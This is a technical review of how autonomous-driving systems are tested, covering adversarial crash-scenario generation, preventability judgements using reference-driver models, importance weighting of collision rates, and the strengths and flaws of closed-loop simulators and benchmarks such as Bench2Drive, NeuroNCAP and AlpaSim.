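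### Searching for a collision

Adversarial generation searches for situations that the particular vehicle under test (the ego vehicle) handles badly, rather than drawing them from a fixed list. A program starts with ordinary traffic, then repeatedly changes how the other vehicles move and reruns the simulation until the ego vehicle crashes. Its objective must reward collisions and include terms that keep the traffic plausible. Without those terms, the easiest way to cause a crash would be unrealistic, such as having a car drive across a field into the ego vehicle.

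Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, minimise a cost with three terms:

cost = D + λA + γO

D is the average distance over the run between the ego vehicle and whichever other vehicle has the lowest average. A is minus the smallest gap between any two of the other vehicles, up to a safety margin, so the cost rises when these vehicles nearly hit each other. O rises as they approach the edge of the road. The weights λ and γ set the importance of plausibility relative to closeness. After each 20-second run, the program calculates how a small change in each steering and acceleration command would alter the cost, and adjusts the commands accordingly. The program found a collision in 82.5% of cases, compared with 68.3% for the best method that did not use these calculations.

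KING's plausibility terms keep vehicles on the road and apart, and a simple model of car motion rules out impossible turns. None of this excludes a manoeuvre that is possible but that no driver would make. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, address this with STRIVE, which first learns from nuScenes recordings how traffic normally moves. The learned model represents each vehicle's future path as a short list of numbers and estimates how likely that list is. STRIVE varies these numbers to minimise

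L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv falls as another vehicle gets closer to the ego vehicle. L_prior penalises movements to which the model assigns low probability, L_init penalises departures from the original recording, and L_coll penalises the other vehicles for colliding with each other or driving off the road.

The recordings contain no collisions, so the model assigns a low probability to any path that ends in one. Rempe and colleagues found that a strong L_prior made crashes hard to produce, so they reduce L_prior and L_init almost to zero for whichever vehicle is closest to hitting the ego vehicle. These realism terms therefore constrain the vehicle that causes the crash less than they constrain the bystanders. It still drove more gently than under a simpler method without a traffic model, with an average acceleration of 0.98 m/s² instead of 2.00 m/s². A rule-based planner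 crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals.

A search can find a planner's weaknesses even if the crashes it generates are unlikely. STRIVE produced many crashes with vehicles approaching head-on or from behind, because the planner could not change lanes. Retuning the planner on a mix of generated and ordinary scenes reduced its collision rate in held-out generated scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but increased it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%.

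Searches also tend to find the same crash repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to objectives that reward closeness to a collision, because a search then keeps modifying the few scenarios that are already near misses. The paper's program first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles would reach the same spot within a short time of each other, then tries to turn them into collisions. On straight roads, it found up to 12 types of collision involving Baidu's Apollo software, compared with 6 for the method it was based on.

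After a search ends, the other vehicles usually repeat the paths it found, so a crash may depend on exact timing. Hanselmann and colleagues tested this with a driving agent that had crashed in every one of a set of held-out KING scenarios. After further training on ordinary traffic alone, it crashed in only 57% of them. Slightly different driving was enough to avoid a crash in the other 43%, and the agent need not have learned anything about avoiding collisions. Adding KING scenarios to the training reduced the rate to 29%. The collision rate also fell from 17.5% to 8.1% in a separate set of hand-designed junction scenarios, which is better evidence of real improvement.

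### Predicting the ego vehicle's response

A search has to judge which manoeuvre is most likely to end in a crash, and this depends on how the ego vehicle responds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, break the problem into three factors, and SSAD adopts the same formula. For a given scene,

P(manoeuvre, response | collision) ∝ P(manoeuvre) × P(response | manoeuvre) × P(collision | manoeuvre, response)

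The search scores each manoeuvre another driver could make using three factors: how likely the driver is to make it, how likely the ego vehicle is to respond in a particular way, and whether the two paths then meet. It multiplies these factors for each possible response, adds up the products, and picks the manoeuvre with the highest total.

Suppose a car in the next lane has a 90% chance of staying there, a 9% chance of cutting in normally and a 1% chance of cutting in abruptly. The ego vehicle crashes only if it brakes too late. The figures below are invented.

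| | Likelihood | Brakes too late, clear weather | Score | Brakes too late, fog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-in | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 | 20% | 0.0180 |
| Abrupt cut-in | 1% | 30% | 0.0030 | 50% | 0.0050 |

The search selects the abrupt cut-in when the weather is clear. In fog, the ordinary cut-in is more than three times as dangerous as the abrupt one, because it is much more common and the ego vehicle often detects it too late. A search that assumes clear weather would therefore miss the more dangerous scenario in fog.

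In practice, the ego response is the least accurately represented of the three factors. Models trained on recorded traffic can estimate how likely a manoeuvre is, and geometry is enough to check whether two paths meet. But the response depends on everything inside the ego vehicle, including its perception errors, and most methods simplify it drastically.

CAT stores the ego vehicle's most recent runs through a scene and looks for a manoeuvre by the other car that would have caused a collision on those runs. It keeps each stored run's probability the same for every candidate manoeuvre, so the second factor no longer depends on the manoeuvre. The ego vehicle can still respond when the chosen scenario is played, and may avoid the predicted crash. The formula also assumes that the ego vehicle reacts to the other car but the other driver does not change plan in response to the ego vehicle, such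 as when it brakes.

STRIVE and KING run the actual driving software during the search, which is a clear improvement. But STRIVE gives its planner the true positions of all other vehicles, and KING gives them to the agent in its main experiments. SafeBench's main agents receive four numbers from the simulator, one of which indicates whether there is a vehicle ahead. None of these agents can miss an object or misjudge its speed.

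KING also tested TransFuser, an end-to-end model that uses simulated camera and lidar data. TransFuser and the agent with perfect information each crashed in at least 80% of scenarios. The two agents differ in other ways, and the search tailored its scenarios to each of them, so the similar rates don't show that perception is unimportant.

### Static and dynamic hazards

SSAD tests perception by exposing detectors to static hazards, such as fog, sensor noise and deliberate attacks. It tests driving systems against dynamic hazards, meaning dangerous behaviour by other road users.

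In the detector tests, simulated snow cut the mAP of the camera detector FCOS3D from 29.8 to 2.1. In the driving tests, Li and colleagues trained one of the surrounding vehicles to head for a point where it would conflict with the ego vehicle. On one CARLA map, this raised the collision rate of their PPO agent from 34% to 81%, and that of CARLA's built-in autopilot from 1% to 17%. They tested snow only on the detectors, not in the driving tests, so the framework as they used it cannot reveal a crash that requires both snow and a conflicting vehicle.

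The two separate results don't determine the joint risk. The snow score doesn't show which missed detections matter or how long they last, and the driving result doesn't show how much delay the planner could tolerate. A vehicle might handle a late detection in calm traffic and an aggressive driver in clear weather, but crash when an aggressive driver appears in snow.

Other benchmarks have the same gap. SafeBench changes the colour, type and orientation of objects to test detectors, but only in a fixed scene, separately from its driving tests. Safety2Drive can add 20 kinds of corruption, at five severities, to any of its driving tests. However, it reports results with corruptions only for detectors, and tests the four driving systems without them. In the pedestrian-crossing test, snow reduces the camera detector's average precision from 0.88 to 0.07, but this score covers only cars, not the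 pedestrian.

The number of tests required is one likely reason for testing the hazards separately. Combining 70 test items with 20 corruptions at five severities gives 7,000 tests, even without varying speed or distance. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Song, Hu and colleagues, also reports that existing datasets under-represent combined environmental conditions, so developers have little evidence about which combinations to try first.

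### Which collisions a driver could have avoided

If several cars box in the ego vehicle, it will crash however well it drives, so the result doesn't help improve the planner. SafeBench keeps scenarios in which at least two agents fail, which may favour such cases. STRIVE and KING try to remove them. After finding a collision, STRIVE keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe. It found one for 87% of the rule-based planner's collisions and discarded the rest. KING runs the scenario with a rule-based expert driving, and the expert failed in about 20% of cases.

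Both checks are lenient because they use information that no driver has. STRIVE's search is given the other vehicles' future movements, and KING's expert predicts them from privileged simulator data. A driver who knew that a car would cut in sharply in three seconds could start slowing down immediately. "Solvable" therefore means only that a safe path existed, not that a competent driver would have found it.

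A stricter test uses a reference driver, such as either of the two models of a competent human driver in UN Regulation 157. The simpler model, described earlier, brakes after a fixed delay. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the other, the fuzzy safety model, which brakes gently early on to avoid braking hard later.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h on a congested motorway, and a car in the next lane, travelling at a steady 24 km/h, starts to move into its path. The closing speed is 10 m/s. With the simpler model's delay of 1.15 seconds and braking at 7.6 m/s², and ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force, the distance needed to match the other car's speed is

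10 × 1.15 + 10² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 18.1 metres

If the gap is 25 metres when the car starts to move over, the reference driver avoids a collision with 7 metres to spare, so a crash by the ego vehicle counts as preventable. If the gap is 15 metres, the reference driver closes 11.5 metres of it before starting to brake and hits the car with a speed difference of about 25 km/h, so a crash by the ego vehicle counts as unpreventable.

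But an automated vehicle that starts braking within half a second needs only 11.6 metres, so it could avoid the second crash as well. A human benchmark sets a minimum, and a developer who excludes every "unpreventable" scenario will miss cases in which the vehicle could have done better than a human driver. The 25-metre cut-in also shows how static and dynamic hazards combine. The same vehicle can fail to detect the other car for 1.3 seconds and still avoid a crash. That margin is comfortable in clear weather but may be too short in heavy snow.

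Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), NIEON's response time is based on data from human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. It increases linearly with the ramp-up time, which is roughly how long the conflict takes to become obvious. In the 15-metre cut-in, a driver has to start braking within 0.84 seconds to avoid a crash. NIEON might respond that fast to a sudden swerve but not to a slow drift across the lane line, so it could avoid a crash in one cut-in and not in another with the same gap and speeds.

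Waymo compares its software with NIEON on collisions and injury-causing collisions, in scenarios where another road user creates the conflict. The company can make this test stricter or more lenient by adjusting the response-time model, so the result is hard to interpret without the model's parameters.

A verdict can also depend on how the researcher simplifies the scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared the regulation's driver models in recorded traffic and in versions of the same events reduced to a few parameters. The effect of simplification varied with the type of scenario, the driver model and the pass criterion. In the cut-in example, if the other car accelerates at 2 m/s² as it moves over, as a driver joining a faster lane often would, the reference driver needs only 13.3 metres and avoids the crash in the 15-metre case. A description that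 records only the initial gap and speeds omits this acceleration, so the crash would still be classed as unpreventable.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. It simulates a skilled driver many times and calls a scenario preventable if the driver avoids the collision often enough, though someone still has to choose that threshold. This method suits borderline cases better because attentive people don't all react after exactly 1.15 seconds.

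### From a test collision rate to a crash rate

The collision rate in simulated test scenarios can't be converted into a crash rate on real roads, because none of the methods above produces a random sample of the dangerous situations on those roads. For example, Xu and colleagues say that a vehicle on the road meets a safety-critical scenario about once every 30,000 miles. If a vehicle collides in 20% of such scenarios in simulation, it doesn't follow that it would crash once every 150,000 miles.

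Importance weighting can correct for a skewed sample if its skew is known. Each test result gets a weight equal to how common the scenario is in real traffic divided by how common it is in the test:

estimated collision probability = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

N is the number of tests, cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a collision and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of scenario xᵢ in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the tests. For example, a developer might run 1,000 cut-in tests, half of them abrupt, when only one in 1,000 real cut-ins is abrupt.

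| | Share of real cut-ins | Share of tests | Weight | Collisions in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 of 500 |
| Abrupt | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 200 of 500 |

The test collision rate is 20%, but the weighted estimate is 200 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.04% of cut-ins. Converting this to a rate per mile also requires the frequency of cut-ins. At one every 10 miles, the vehicle would have a cut-in collision every 25,000 miles. If only one cut-in in 10,000 were abrupt, the same test results would imply a collision about every 250,000 miles.

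The estimate is also sensitive to single outcomes. If one ordinary cut-in had ended in a collision, its large weight would have raised the estimate from 0.04% to 0.24%. If such crashes are rare enough that 500 tests usually contain none, most test campaigns will underestimate the risk, and an occasional one will produce a much higher figure. Xu and colleagues warn that classical importance sampling can consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems. Excluding scenarios from the test altogether is a worse problem, because weighting the results cannot account for collisions that could have occurred in those scenarios.

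An adversarial search returns the most dangerous scenario it can find, so q is usually unknown and the formula can't be applied. Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, ran 2,000 searches in simulated Hong Kong traffic, and 85% of them produced a collision. There were no collisions when the vehicle whose actions they were searching followed its normal driving rules. The 85% measures how well the search works, and a better search would increase it without making any vehicle less safe. STRIVE kept fewer than 500 of its 1,200 recorded sequences, choosing those that looked likely to yield a useful crash, so its 27.4% applies only to that favourable selection.

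Methods that draw scenarios from a known distribution can apply the formula. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* estimates p from traffic data and uses importance sampling to reduce the number of simulations. Dense reinforcement learning trains the surrounding vehicles to be dangerous while keeping track of the weights, and researchers have tried it on a test track. Both approaches depend on estimates of how often rare manoeuvres occur, and these manoeuvres have the least data. The traffic data also come from traffic around human drivers. A cautious automated vehicle that leaves a larger gap may lead to more cut-ins, which would change p.

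Even without weights, a collision rate can rank two vehicles that drive the same scenarios, if the scenarios favour neither. If a developer uses KING to find scenarios that defeat version 1 of a driving system and then tests version 2 on them, version 2 has an unfair advantage. The agent whose collision rate fell from 100% to 57% after ordinary training demonstrates this. A fairer comparison would run a new search against each version, with the same computing time and plausibility terms.

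## Closed-loop simulation and traffic that responds

In a closed-loop test of an end-to-end driving model, the model's actions change what the cameras see, so the simulator must generate new images at each step. Generating realistic images takes a lot of computing. Many researchers have therefore scored these models on fixed recordings, which takes less computing but can produce the wrong ranking.

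### Why open-loop scores mislead

The usual open-loop score is the average distance between the path a model plans and the path the human driver took. The next frame shows the road from the human driver's position regardless of the model's plan, so the model's mistakes never accumulate.

Suppose a model driving at 50 km/h turns the car half a degree too far left every half-second. On a recording, each plan starts from the human driver's position and is only 6 centimetres off half a second later. In a closed loop, the errors add up. After three seconds the car points 3 degrees off course and has drifted 1.3 metres, enough to put an ordinary car over the line of a 3.5-metre lane. The cameras then show the road from an angle that is rare in the training data, so the next plan may be worse.

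A model can even get a good open-loop score without seeing the road. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, report that a model given only the ego vehicle's own state, such as its location and speed, had errors on nuScenes similar to those of complex camera-based models. About three-quarters of nuScenes frames only require driving straight on, so continuing the current motion is usually a good guess. Textbook planners benefit from the same information. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), one that starts from the measured speed and acceleration had an error of 0.735 metres, compared with 0.947 for UniAD's own planner. (It also collided less often on a strict check, 0.14% against 0.53%, so it wasn't merely exploiting the metric.)

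More varied recordings reveal the weakness of a model that plans from the car's own motion without perceiving its surroundings. On Jia and colleagues' *Bench2Drive* recordings, which cover 44 kinds of situation fairly evenly, one such model, AD-MLP, had an open-loop error of 3.64 metres. In closed-loop driving, it completed none of the 220 test routes successfully. A very large open-loop error is therefore a useful warning, but *Bench2Drive* and *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) show that smaller differences in this error are not.

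| Benchmark | Model | Open-loop error | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | UniAD | 0.73 m | 9.5% |
| Bench2Drive | VAD | 0.91 m | 10.0% |
| Bench2Drive | TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 26.8% |
| DriveE2E | VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |
| DriveE2E | UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |

On Bench2Drive, TCP-traj had more than twice UniAD's open-loop error but almost three times its success rate, so open-loop error did not reflect which system drove better. TCP-traj may have driven better because it learned partly from the internal features of an expert program.

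### NAVSIM's short simulated future

NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It shows a model one recorded moment, takes the path it plans for the next four seconds, and simulates the car driving that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score has this form:

score = no collision × stays on the road × weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort

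The first two terms multiply the rest, so a collision can reduce the whole score to zero. A path that differs from the human driver's can still get the maximum score, which is a clear improvement on measuring the distance between the two paths.

However, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfortably Stuck* that the model plans only once, so its errors cannot compound. NAVSIM v2 adds slightly altered starting positions to test whether a model can recover, but it still scores a single plan from each one.

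*DriveZero* (2026) presents the first end-to-end model to beat the human driver's score of 94.8 out of 100 on the original NAVSIM. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, a version trained on more data averaged 46.6. The two scales differ, but a model that matches a human over NAVSIM's four seconds evidently still has trouble when its own driving affects the situations it faces next.

### One cycle of a closed-loop simulator

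Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A renderer draws what each camera would see from the car's current position.
2. The driving model plans a path from these images, the car's speed and a command such as "left".
3. A controller converts the path into a steering angle δ and an acceleration a.
4. A vehicle model calculates where the car will be at the next step.

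The vehicle model keeps track of the car's position (x, y), heading θ and speed v. With L as the distance between the axles, it applies

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a

Suppose a car with axles 2.7 metres apart is travelling at 15 m/s, and the controller steers 2 degrees left and brakes at 4 m/s². After a 0.1-second step, the car has moved 1.5 metres, turned 1.1 degrees and slowed to 14.6 m/s. The simulator also advances the other road users by 0.1 seconds, and the renderer draws the next images from the car's new position.

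Parts of the simulator outside the driving model can determine the result. This vehicle model leaves out delays, friction and suspension, so a wet road doesn't lengthen the stopping distance. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passed a model's plans directly to the controller in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator. When a plan required more braking than the car could deliver, the controller steered to try to reach the planned positions instead, and the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes.

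### Images from a game engine

CARLA, the most widely used simulator for end-to-end models, renders its streets with a game engine. Researchers can put any vehicle or pedestrian anywhere, in any weather, and repeat the scene exactly.

Bench2Drive tests driving models in CARLA on 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenarios, such as a cut-in, an opening car door or a pedestrian crossing. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one scenario. The success rate is the share of routes that a model completes in time and without a traffic violation. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. A car that covers 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44 if it runs two. Jia and colleagues made the routes short because penalties on CARLA's older routes of 7 to 10 kilometres accumulated until every system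 scored below 10 out of 100.

The best model in the 2024 results succeeded on 31% of routes. In June 2026, *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported a success rate of 55% and a driving score of 77.9. Better driving may not account for the whole rise. The driving score of an older model, TCP-ctrl, went from 18.6 in the 2024 results to 30.5 in the 2026 comparison, so the scoring or set-up probably changed too.

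A more serious problem is that Bench2Drive's controller sometimes steers by the route instead of the model's plan. It compares the angle implied by the plan with the angle towards the next point on the route, and uses the route angle if that is smaller or if the car is far off its path. In some scenarios it used the route angle in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this feature on a ten-route subset of the benchmark, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A dummy driver that ignored all sensor data and followed the route at a constant 18 km/h scored 48.6 with the default controller, so the default score hardly distinguished it from UniAD and VAD. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is too large to dismiss.

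The benchmark's comfort score has a similar flaw, because a stationary car always counts as comfortable. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97.

Game-engine images also look different from real ones. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on CARLA images and got a vehicle-detection score of 0.632 on other CARLA images but 0.129 on nuScenes images. When trained on nuScenes instead, the same detector scored 0.591 on nuScenes images. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences between the sensors. A developer therefore usually has to retrain a model before testing it in CARLA, so the model tested is not the one used on the road.

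### Images from recordings and from generative models

NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and AlpaSim reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. NeuroNCAP uses a neural radiance field, a network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene, while HUGSIM represents the scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs (Gaussian splatting). Both simulators can draw the street from positions the recording car never visited, and move, add or remove vehicles.

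Developers can take a model trained on real images and test it in these streets without retraining it. UniAD's nuScenes detection score was 0.490 on the original images and 0.489 on NeuroNCAP's versions of them. VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. However, this comparison used views from the recorded path and left out pedestrians. The images deteriorate when the car strays far from that path or comes very close to another object, as it does just before a crash.

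Generative models can produce images of streets that no camera has recorded. The platform in *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an image generator the positions of lane markings and road users to produce matching camera views. This allows any arrangement of traffic, but the images are less faithful. UniAD's mAP was 37.9 on real nuScenes images and 18.5 on images generated from the same labels, and it was lower still on images from the other two generators in the comparison. The generated images may therefore contribute to a model's crashes in such a simulation.

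### NeuroNCAP

NeuroNCAP evaluates models in emergencies based on Euro NCAP's collision-avoidance tests. Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 recordings from the nuScenes validation set. For each scenario, they removed all moving road users, then reinserted one vehicle on a course that would cause a collision in about four seconds if neither vehicle changed speed or direction. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

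In the stationary scenarios, a vehicle is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle can avoid a collision by braking or steering. In the frontal scenarios, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane, and the ego vehicle has to steer because braking would only soften the impact. In the side scenarios, a vehicle crosses from one side, and the ego vehicle can brake or pass in front of it.

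A run scores 5 if there is no collision. Otherwise,

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / reference speed)

The reference speed is what the impact speed would be if the ego vehicle did nothing. If the reference speed is 15 m/s and the planner reduces the impact speed to 6 m/s, the run scores 4 × (1 − 6/15) = 2.4.

| Planner | Score | Collisions, average | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
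| UniAD, uncorrected | 0.73 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 1.84 | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 0.66 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected | 2.75 | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, using UniAD's perception | 2.65 | 69.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The correction moves the planned path away from places where the model predicts other road users will be. UniAD normally includes it, but VAD doesn't.

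The braking rule keeps the car going straight at a constant speed and brakes for anything within 2 metres of the car's centre line and less than two seconds away. Using UniAD's perception, it hit the stationary vehicle in 9.6% of runs, compared with 87.8% for UniAD's uncorrected plan. UniAD's perception therefore provided the information needed to brake, but its planner failed to use it, as in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues. The correction helped, but it shifts each point of the path separately, and in some runs it steered the car into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

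The score is hard to interpret without the collision rate. The corrected VAD and the braking rule have almost the same score, but VAD avoided about half of the collisions and the braking rule only 30%. The braking rule scored almost as well because its collisions happened at lower speeds.

Newer models have lower collision rates. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) measured 28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for DiffusionDrive, another end-to-end model. They classify 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions as planning failures because it had detected the other vehicle. But they count a vehicle as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. A model could stay well within that limit and still miss the vehicle for long enough to delay braking by a second or more.

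Their training experiment is better evidence. They generated 50 dangerous scenes for each model, calculated a safe escape for each scene, and retrained only the planning part of the model. The collision rate fell to 12.2% for SparseDrive and 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Perception stayed the same, so better planning alone must have prevented about half of the collisions. But the size of the improvement depended on whether the scenes matched the model. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on its own scenes and by only 6.7 after training on SparseDrive's.

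Goldshmidt and colleagues built 356 pairs of Euro NCAP scenarios in CARLA that penalize needless braking, which NeuroNCAP doesn't do. Each pair has one scenario with a hazard and one without, and a planner has to pass both, as in their DCA-Bench.

### Gen-NCAP and DriveE2E

Ljungbergh and colleagues designed every NeuroNCAP scenario by hand. *Gen-NCAP*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, creates scenarios from text descriptions such as "a white car is driving directly ahead". A generative model builds the object, and a language model chooses its size and path. The simulator then inserts the object into a reconstructed street, and a video model cleans up the images. The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types, made from 47 nuScenes recordings. UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive each collided in 85% to 88% of the scenarios.

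These results are hard to reconcile with those from NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive's collision rate was 28.0% on NeuroNCAP and 87.6% on Gen-NCAP, while DiffusionDrive's was 37.5% and 85.0%, so the two models also switched order. Even with a stationary vehicle ahead, DiffusionDrive crashed in 7% of NeuroNCAP runs and 75% of Gen-NCAP runs. The Gen-NCAP scenarios may be harder, the inserted objects may look unlike those the models were trained on, or the two teams may have run the models differently. Until the cause is known, neither benchmark's collision rates are good evidence of how often these models would crash elsewhere.

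Gen-NCAP has its own score, which is 100 without a collision and otherwise

100 / (1 + k × s × v)

Here k is a weight for the type of object, s is its size and v is the ego vehicle's speed at impact. A car that stops and is then hit therefore scores 100, as if there had been no collision. NeuroNCAP's formula avoids this by using the relative speed of the two vehicles.

DriveE2E takes its traffic from 800 clips, selected from 100 hours of video that roadside cameras filmed at 15 intersections in Beijing. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the intersections in CARLA, including the weather, time of day and traffic lights. UniAD, the best of the models tested, succeeded in all the scenarios that only required stopping at a red light, but in just 46% of those involving pedestrians or cyclists.

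### The openpilot study and other 2026 results

Some of the best closed-loop results so far come from a 2026 competition that NVIDIA held in AlpaSim. A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, and the run gets full marks if the ego vehicle covers at least 80% of the distance the recorded car covered.

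Gao and colleagues finished third with a model called Lao Siji. They started from openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software used on real roads, which could follow a lane and a lead vehicle but not turn at intersections. They let it drive in AlpaSim, recorded the positions it ended up in, and trained 5% of its parameters so that it would steer back from them. The table compares Lao Siji with other models on three benchmarks.

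| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score but failed completely in half of the AlpaSim scenes. This comparison is somewhat unfair because only Lao Siji and py123d_garage were trained in AlpaSim. None of the models were trained on HUGSIM, where WA-JEPA matches those two and DrivoR remains well behind. Lao Siji's 0.907 is also probably a little high, since Gao and colleagues chose its final version using the same 433 scenes.

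The training improved steering but not braking. The model caused a front collision in 15 scenes after training on human recordings alone, and still in 15 after all the training in AlpaSim. Lao Siji's safety in traffic came mostly from openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written rule that limits speed accordingly. Without that rule, front collisions rose to 76.

Parts of HUGSIM's scoring reward a car for standing still, as Bench2Drive's comfort score does. Unmodified openpilot had the best collision-avoidance result of the models in the table, but it completed an average of only 22% of each route. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues add that HUGSIM's overall score, taken from NAVSIM, rates the path the model plans at each moment rather than the path the car drives.

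### Traffic that repeats a recording

DriveE2E and the AlpaSim competition use log replay, so the other road users move as they did in the recording. Yu and colleagues chose it for DriveE2E because the behaviour is real, the tests are repeatable, and current models of reactive drivers can behave erratically at busy intersections. The drawback is that the other road users don't react when the tested system drives differently from the recorded driver.

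A driver following the ego vehicle, for example, will not slow down if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded car did. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added an emergency brake to their AlpaSim entry. The brake uses a separate detector and overrides the model when an obstacle in the ego vehicle's path requires hard braking. In 64% of the front collisions without it, the model's last plan included no braking. With the brake, scenes with a collision caused by the ego vehicle fell from an average of 34 to 11 out of 150. But in the first set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind rose from 15 to 25.

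Under AlpaSim's rules, those rear-end collisions are not the ego vehicle's fault and only stop it from earning more progress. Some of them may reflect a real danger of sudden braking, while in others a human driver behind the ego vehicle would have slowed down. Log replay can't separate the two cases. Hiratsuka and colleagues also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so the improvement may be smaller on other scenes.

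Driving faster than the recorded car also causes problems. Gao and colleagues know the human driver's timing for 35 of Lao Siji's front collisions. In 31 of them, Lao Siji was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds, and was entering intersections while traffic that the human had let pass was still crossing. Many of these may be genuine errors of judgement, but replayed cars never brake for the ego vehicle, as real drivers might have. Likewise, a car that merged into a gap left by the human driver will merge at the same moment even if the ego vehicle is now in it.

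### One merge, three verdicts

Suppose the ego vehicle joins a motorway at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and then accelerates at 1 m/s². In the recording, a car in the lane it is joining travels at 25 m/s and would be 10 metres behind when the ego vehicle crosses the line. The ego vehicle drives the same way in all three tests.

With log replay, the other car stays at 25 m/s. After t seconds, the gap in metres is

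10 − 5t + 0.5t²

The gap reaches zero after 2.8 seconds, and the other car hits the ego vehicle from behind. With reactive traffic, the other car brakes at 2 m/s² after a one-second delay. The gap is 5.5 metres when braking begins and never falls below 2.8 metres. With adversarial traffic, the other car starts accelerating at 2 m/s² two seconds before the merge. When the ego vehicle crosses the line, the other car is 6 metres behind and approaching at 9 m/s.

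| Traffic | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Rear-end collision after 2.8 s at a closing speed of 8 km/h | A collision, but not the ego vehicle's fault under AlpaSim's rules |
| Reactive | No collision | Pass |
| Adversarial | Collision after 0.6 s at a closing speed of 35 km/h, while the ego vehicle is still changing lanes | Fail, if the ego vehicle should have noticed the other car accelerating |

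The reactive result depends on how quickly the other driver is assumed to react. If the simulated driver took more than about 2.3 seconds, the vehicles would collide. Most drivers would react sooner, but one who was looking at a phone might not. If simulated drivers always brake in time, an ego vehicle can pass the tests even if it routinely cuts in front of other vehicles.

Geng and colleagues compared log replay and adversarial traffic on the same 500 road segments. The ego vehicle first drives each segment with replayed traffic. The platform then uses that run to choose a dangerous path for one other car, much as CAT does, and runs the segment again. UniAD completed 87% of segments with replayed traffic and 40% with the adversarial car, while VAD's rate fell from 81% to 41%. Both runs used the same image generator, so poor images alone can't explain the drop. However, the platform doesn't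 check whether a competent driver could have avoided the adversarial car, and that car follows its path without responding to the ego vehicle during the second run.

The benchmarks differ widely in how they handle other road users.

| Benchmark | Images | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | Recorded, for one plan | Log replay for four seconds |
| nuPlan | None; the planner gets object positions | Log replay or reactive |
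| Bench2Drive | Game engine | Controlled by software, with a scripted hazard |
| DriveE2E | Game engine | Log replay |
| NeuroNCAP | Reconstructed | One vehicle on a fixed path |
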